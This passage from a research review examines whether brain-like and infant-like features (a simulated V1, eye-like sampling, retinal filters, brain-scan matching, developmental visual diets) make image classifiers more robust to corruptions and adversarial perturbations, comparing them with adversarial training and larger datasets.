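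They then replaced the first block of ResNet-50 with a fixed model of V1, which processes a picture in three steps:

1. A bank of 512 filters responds to stripes of different widths and angles. The researchers drew the filters' properties from measurements of monkey neurons.
2. Half the filters act like V1's simple cells, which respond to a stripe in an exact position. The other half act like complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
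3. Random noise is added to every response, with a variance equal to the response itself, roughly as in real neurons.

The average response to a picture is 0.324 spikes in a 25-millisecond window. The typical noise is the square root of that, 0.57, which is larger than the response. Ordinary training sets the weights in the rest of the network.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for this network and three others based on ResNet-50. The attack figures are averages over several weak multi-step attacks. The attacks that limited the change to each pixel value allowed at most one brightness level out of 255.

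| Network | Clean pictures | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Simulated V1 | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Training on adversarial noise and restyled pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

The simulated V1 greatly improved accuracy against attacks but raised accuracy on corruptions by only 1.2 percentage points. Dapello and colleagues emphasise the average of the two accuracies, on which their network came first with 45.6%. Each of the other two defences was better at the task it was designed for.

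Removing parts of the simulated V1 showed that the noise mattered most. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, while accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures rose slightly. However, adding only noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the total improvement. Drawing the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, instead of matching their distribution in monkeys, made no clear difference.

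Randomness can also mask gradients, so the researchers averaged ten estimates of the gradient at every step of the attack. Larger changes eventually reduced the network's accuracy to zero, and attacks with more steps did more damage, as expected. When the researchers switched the noise off during the attack, the network kept more than half of its advantage, so training with noise had evidently made the later layers more robust.

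The experiment is good evidence that one change based on biology can make a network more robust to small attacks, but weaker evidence that the robustness comes from resembling V1. The versions with and without noise predicted V1's responses about equally well, yet the one with noise was far more robust, so the original correlation can't be the whole explanation. Random noise is also an ordinary engineering tool that others had already used as a defence.

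### Sampling pictures as the eye does

The retina has far more light-sensing cells at its centre than towards its edges, so people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Another 2020 paper, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, by Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, resampled pictures in the same way, densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere. The network averaged its answers over five such points. V1 neurons respond to areas of different sizes, and a second version imitated this by taking four crops around each point, from small to large, and shrinking them all to the same size.

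Under small attacks, both eye-like networks were more accurate than the ordinary networks, by up to about 30 percentage points depending on the attack and the dataset. The gains were limited to changes of about five brightness levels or less. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did better, and both eye-like networks' accuracy fell to about zero once the attack could change each pixel value by 13 levels.

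The gain in robustness probably comes from the unevenness of the eye-like sampling. In control experiments, a network given five ordinary crops was less robust than the one with eye-like sampling, so using several views does not explain the gain. Reducing the resolution evenly and enlarging the picture again made networks less robust. Vuyyuru and colleagues suggest that uneven sampling leads the network to use larger features. Their attacks passed the gradient through the sampling step, and they did not see the usual warning signs of gradient masking.

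Eye-like sampling raised accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 59.5% to 62.9%, though the five ordinary crops alone reached 61.3%. The version with crops of different sizes scored only 56.3%.

### A retinal filter that hides the gradient

Light-sensing cells in the retina also exchange current with their neighbours through electrical connections called gap junctions. Current flows from the more excited cell to the less excited one, which smooths out differences between them. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this process for 300 milliseconds on each picture and passed the result to an ordinary network.

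The filter appeared to work very well on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. ResNet-50 with the filter kept 47.5% accuracy under a multi-step attack, and 83.1% after training with salt-and-pepper noise. Simpler ways to clean up the pictures, such as JPEG compression, left accuracy at about 10%.

The second figure fails one of the checks for gradient masking. A one-step attack, which should be weaker, reduced the same network's accuracy further, to 75.7%. Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a network of 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond, which let them calculate the gradient through it. Attacks that used this gradient eliminated the filter's advantage. The researchers conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

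They suggest that the eye may benefit from the same effect, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. This doesn't follow, because someone attacking human vision would calculate the gradient on a computer model of the eye and wouldn't need that feedback. The filter may still be useful for removing ordinary noise, as in earlier work.

### Training networks to match brain scans

Researchers can also train a network to respond to pictures as a brain does, instead of building in a part of the visual system. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues did this with recordings from mice and reported that the network became more robust to noise and attacks. A later method, called neural guidance, uses brain scans of people. While the network learns to classify pictures, its training also pushes its second-to-last layer towards the pattern of activity that the same pictures produced in one area of the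 human brain.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, trained networks to match brain activity from seven areas, from V1 up to areas involved in recognising objects. Networks matched to higher areas became more robust. Networks trained to match random signals, or real brain activity that belonged to different pictures, did not gain the same robustness. The mismatched version keeps the brain data and removes only the link between picture and response, so the benefit must come from information in that link.

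It is less clear what that information is. One popular theory involves spatial frequency, which is how finely light and dark alternate across a picture. Low frequencies, such as three cycles across the image, carry coarse structure, while high ones carry fine detail. Adversarial perturbations often exploit fine detail, so brain data might help by teaching the network to rely on coarse structure. It might instead teach the network to rely on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, since people recognise objects poorly when noise covers that band.

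Shao and colleagues measured which frequencies a network relied on by examining the attacks that fooled it. When an attack can change the input only slightly, it concentrates on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Across the guided networks and controls, robustness rose with reliance on the middle band (correlation 0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87). These correlations look like compelling support for the theory.

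The researchers then tested this directly by training new networks with 30% or 50% of the pictures altered so that only the chosen band was intact and the other frequencies were scrambled. As intended, the networks came to rely more on the chosen band. But those that relied more on the middle band became less robust, and those that relied more on coarse structure became slightly more robust at best, even though their reliance had shifted much further than in the networks trained on brain data. Networks trained to favour both bands were less robust than those trained in the ordinary way.

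So a nearly perfect correlation did not identify the cause, at least for the middle band. Shao and colleagues think relying on certain frequencies is a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They suspect the real cause is how the network arranges categories, with the pictures in each category close together and easy to separate from the rest, but this experiment did not test that idea.

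### The developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, pale and nearly colourless world. Some researchers think this helps, because a child who can't yet see fine detail has to learn from large shapes. Children born with cataracts miss normal early vision, and even after surgery they can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of a face fit together. But cataracts block much more than fine detail, so this is only weak evidence that blur itself is useful.

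A network's vision is much easier to control. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to alter a network's training pictures. They call the result a developmental visual diet. It has three parts:

- Acuity, or sharpness. A newborn's acuity of about 20/600 means that she has to be 20 feet from something that an adult can make out at 600. For a picture 100 pixels wide, the researchers imitate this with a blur of 4 pixels, which shrinks to 0.13 pixels at normal adult acuity.
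- Contrast sensitivity, or the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. The computer breaks each picture into wave patterns of different frequencies and deletes the faint ones.
- Colour. The computer mixes a grey copy of the picture with the original, starting with only the grey one.

The rule for contrast is the least familiar. In the main version of the diet, up to the age of about 12, it is

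```
delete a pattern if its power < 0.0001 × (power of the strongest pattern)

× (1 - contrast sensitivity)
```

Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest adult level. At 0, every pattern with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power disappears. At 0.8, the limit falls to one fifty-thousandth, so more of the picture remains.

In the main version, one pass through the training pictures counts as two months of life, so the network reaches age 25 halfway through its 300 passes. Two other versions make the infant phase stronger or weaker. The table gives results for ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures.

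| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Weaker diet | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Main diet | 0.83 | 4.3 points lower than ordinary |
| Stronger diet | 0.90 | not stated |

The strongest version comes close to the human shape bias of 0.96. Shape bias also increased in eight other network designs, including vision transformers, and with two other collections of pictures. Outside the cue-conflict test, the stronger diet raised recognition of shapes hidden in scenes from 9% to 36%, which is above Gemini 2.0 Flash's 21% but far below people.

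Under the strongest corruptions, the main diet gave about twice the accuracy of ordinary training for noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times for faults such as heavy compression. The blur result is the least surprising, since the network had trained on blurred pictures. The noise and weather results are better evidence because the diet contains neither.

Accuracy under a multi-step attack rose from 11% to 39%, but the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The usual limit for testing defences on ImageNet is 16 times as large, so this real improvement doesn't show that the network would survive a standard test. Gradient masking is less likely here than with the retinal filter, because the diet changes only the training pictures. The finished network has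 no extra layer or added noise that could hide the gradients the attack uses.

### Which part of the diet matters

Lu and colleagues trained separate networks on every combination of the three parts. Contrast sensitivity had by far the largest effect:

| Part of the diet | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity only | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast only | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

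Contrast also mattered most for robustness. Acuity and colour helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression but did little against noise or bad weather. The researchers explain that blurring keeps all the coarse patterns, both strong and faint. The strong ones carry an object's outline, while the faint ones mostly carry surface texture, so deleting the faint ones leaves the network with little except shape. Each combination was trained only once, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is probably too large to be due to chance.

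To test whether the order matters, the researchers gave a network the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, its shape bias stayed below that of the network trained in the human order. The result held over three training runs. But the comparison covered only shape bias, and a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee greater robustness, as the networks trained on edge maps showed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the human order makes a network more robust or whether the altered pictures would be enough in any order.

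### Other imitations of infant vision

Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, used only blur. They began training with strongly blurred pictures, halved the blur in stages, and removed it after a fifth of the training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this cut the average error on corrupted pictures from 25.0% to 18.8% but raised the error on clean ones from 5.2% to 6.9%. The error on corrupted pictures fell more for the deeper ResNet-56, from 28.7% to 20.4%, but only from 17.0% to 16.4% for ConvNeXt, a more modern design.

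The method is less like infancy than it sounds, because the blur never fully goes away. The researchers found that networks forgot how to handle blurred pictures once training moved on to sharp ones, so they kept mixing some in. On CIFAR-10, the stages last 13, 27 and 160 passes, and each earlier level of blur returns in proportion to its length:

```
strong blur    13 / 200  =   6.5% of pictures in the last stage
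mild blur      27 / 200  =  13.5%
no blur       160 / 200  =  80%
```

So a fifth of the pictures are still blurred at the end of training. In a comparison where the blur stopped abruptly and never returned, the error on corrupted pictures was 23.5%, hardly better than with ordinary training. Blurring a random 20% of pictures throughout training gave 18.0%, compared with 17.6% for the full method in the same experiments. This gap of 0.4 points is too small to support Raj and Gandhi's reading of it as a sign that the early blurred phase helps, because their paper reports both 17.6% and 18.8% for what appears to be the same method on the same test. Most of the benefit seems to come from having some blurred pictures in the training set.

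*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, combined blur and colour with a third feature of infant experience, continuity over time. The networks learned from unlabelled videos. During training, the pictures went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour, each in five stages. Training also made the networks' responses to neighbouring frames more similar, so that they could learn that two views show the same object.

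They report that each of the three features made object recognition more robust to corruptions, and that combining all three worked better than any one alone. They also tried putting the infant phase before standard training, with continuity kept throughout. Networks trained this way were better at recognising objects and judging depth than networks given only standard training, including when they learned from footage from a camera worn by one child.

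The design is more childlike than the developmental visual diet in one respect, because children don't get a label with everything they see. In other respects it imitates childhood only loosely. Neighbouring frames in the main set of videos are about 36 degrees apart around the object, a much bigger jump than an infant sees from one moment to the next. The researchers also gave the infant phase 30% of the training because that share worked best.

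### Whether the studies agree

These studies don't point to the same feature. Lu and colleagues found that contrast contributed most to robustness, while Raj and Gandhi found that blur alone clearly improved it, even against noise and snow. Cai and colleagues report benefits from blur, colour and continuity, but their design has no contrast component, so it can't test the finding about contrast.

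Different comparisons may explain part of the disagreement. In the visual diet experiments, the ordinary networks' training already included some randomly blurred pictures, so infant blur had less to add. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks used as the comparison for fading blur had no such training. Blurring also overlaps with deleting faint patterns, which removes much of the same detail because fine detail in photographs is usually faint.

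All three approaches deprive the network of fine detail for part of its training. This seems to help more with corruptions than with attacks. Fading blur cut an attack's success rate only from 54% to 50%, which fits Shao and colleagues' finding that relying on coarse structure gives little protection.

### Biology beside adversarial training and more data

The experiments with fading blur used the same network and pictures throughout, so they allow a direct comparison with ordinary engineering methods. All figures in the table are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and lower is better. RandAugment is a standard method that applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the training pictures.

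| Training | Error on clean pictures | Error on corrupted pictures | Success rate of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Fading blur | 6.6% | 17.6% | 50.4% |
| RandAugment | 5.0% | 18.8% | 52.1% |
| RandAugment and fading blur | 6.1% | 14.6% | 49.0% |
| Adversarial training | 6.2% | 16.3% | 21.0% |

Adversarial training beat fading blur in every column. Combining fading blur with RandAugment gave the best result on corrupted pictures, so the infant-inspired blur adds something that RandAugment lacks. The comparison doesn't settle whether adversarial training is better than fading blur in general, because adversarial training lowered accuracy on corruptions in the ImageNet experiment with the simulated V1. The two experiments differed in the strength of the attack used in training, among other things.

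Adversarial training protected networks more against gradient attacks than the developmental visual diet did, but the diet did as well or better on most corruptions and needed less than a quarter of the computing time. Under strong salt-and-pepper noise, the diet gave about twice the accuracy of adversarial training. This noise is a corruption because it isn't computed to mislead the network, though Lu and colleagues count it as an attack made without access to the network.

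More data can also make a network robust to corruptions without any new biological feature. Noisy Student and EVA-02 matched or beat people on most of the distorted pictures in their tests after training on very large collections. Biological features may still reduce the amount of data needed, since the visual diet used only 1.5 million pictures, and children also become robust with far less experience than those models had. These experiments don't show whether the diet would still help a model that trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, many of them already blurred or faded.

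Another approach copies human judgements instead of human biology. The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* describes a study in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and German institutions, who trained models to group pictures more like people do. The models became more robust and made fewer errors. This kind of training makes a model more cognitively plausible, but its artificial neurons and the rest of its training are no more human-like than before.

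None of the biological features has replaced adversarial training as a defense against attacks. The simulated V1 came within about a point of adversarial training, but only against very small changes, and eye-like sampling did worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The best evidence that something specific to brains helps comes from matching models to brain scans, because of the mismatched control, but the cause is still unknown.

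The causal reading of the January claim is partly right for images. Some brain-like and child-like features make networks more robust, but so do noise, varied training pictures and more data. These experiments provide no evidence about language, which the January chapter was about. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an infant's blurred vision is training on simple sentences before complex ones. BabyLM entrants have tried that without consistent gains, but they were trying to improve the models' command of language, not their resistance to typos.
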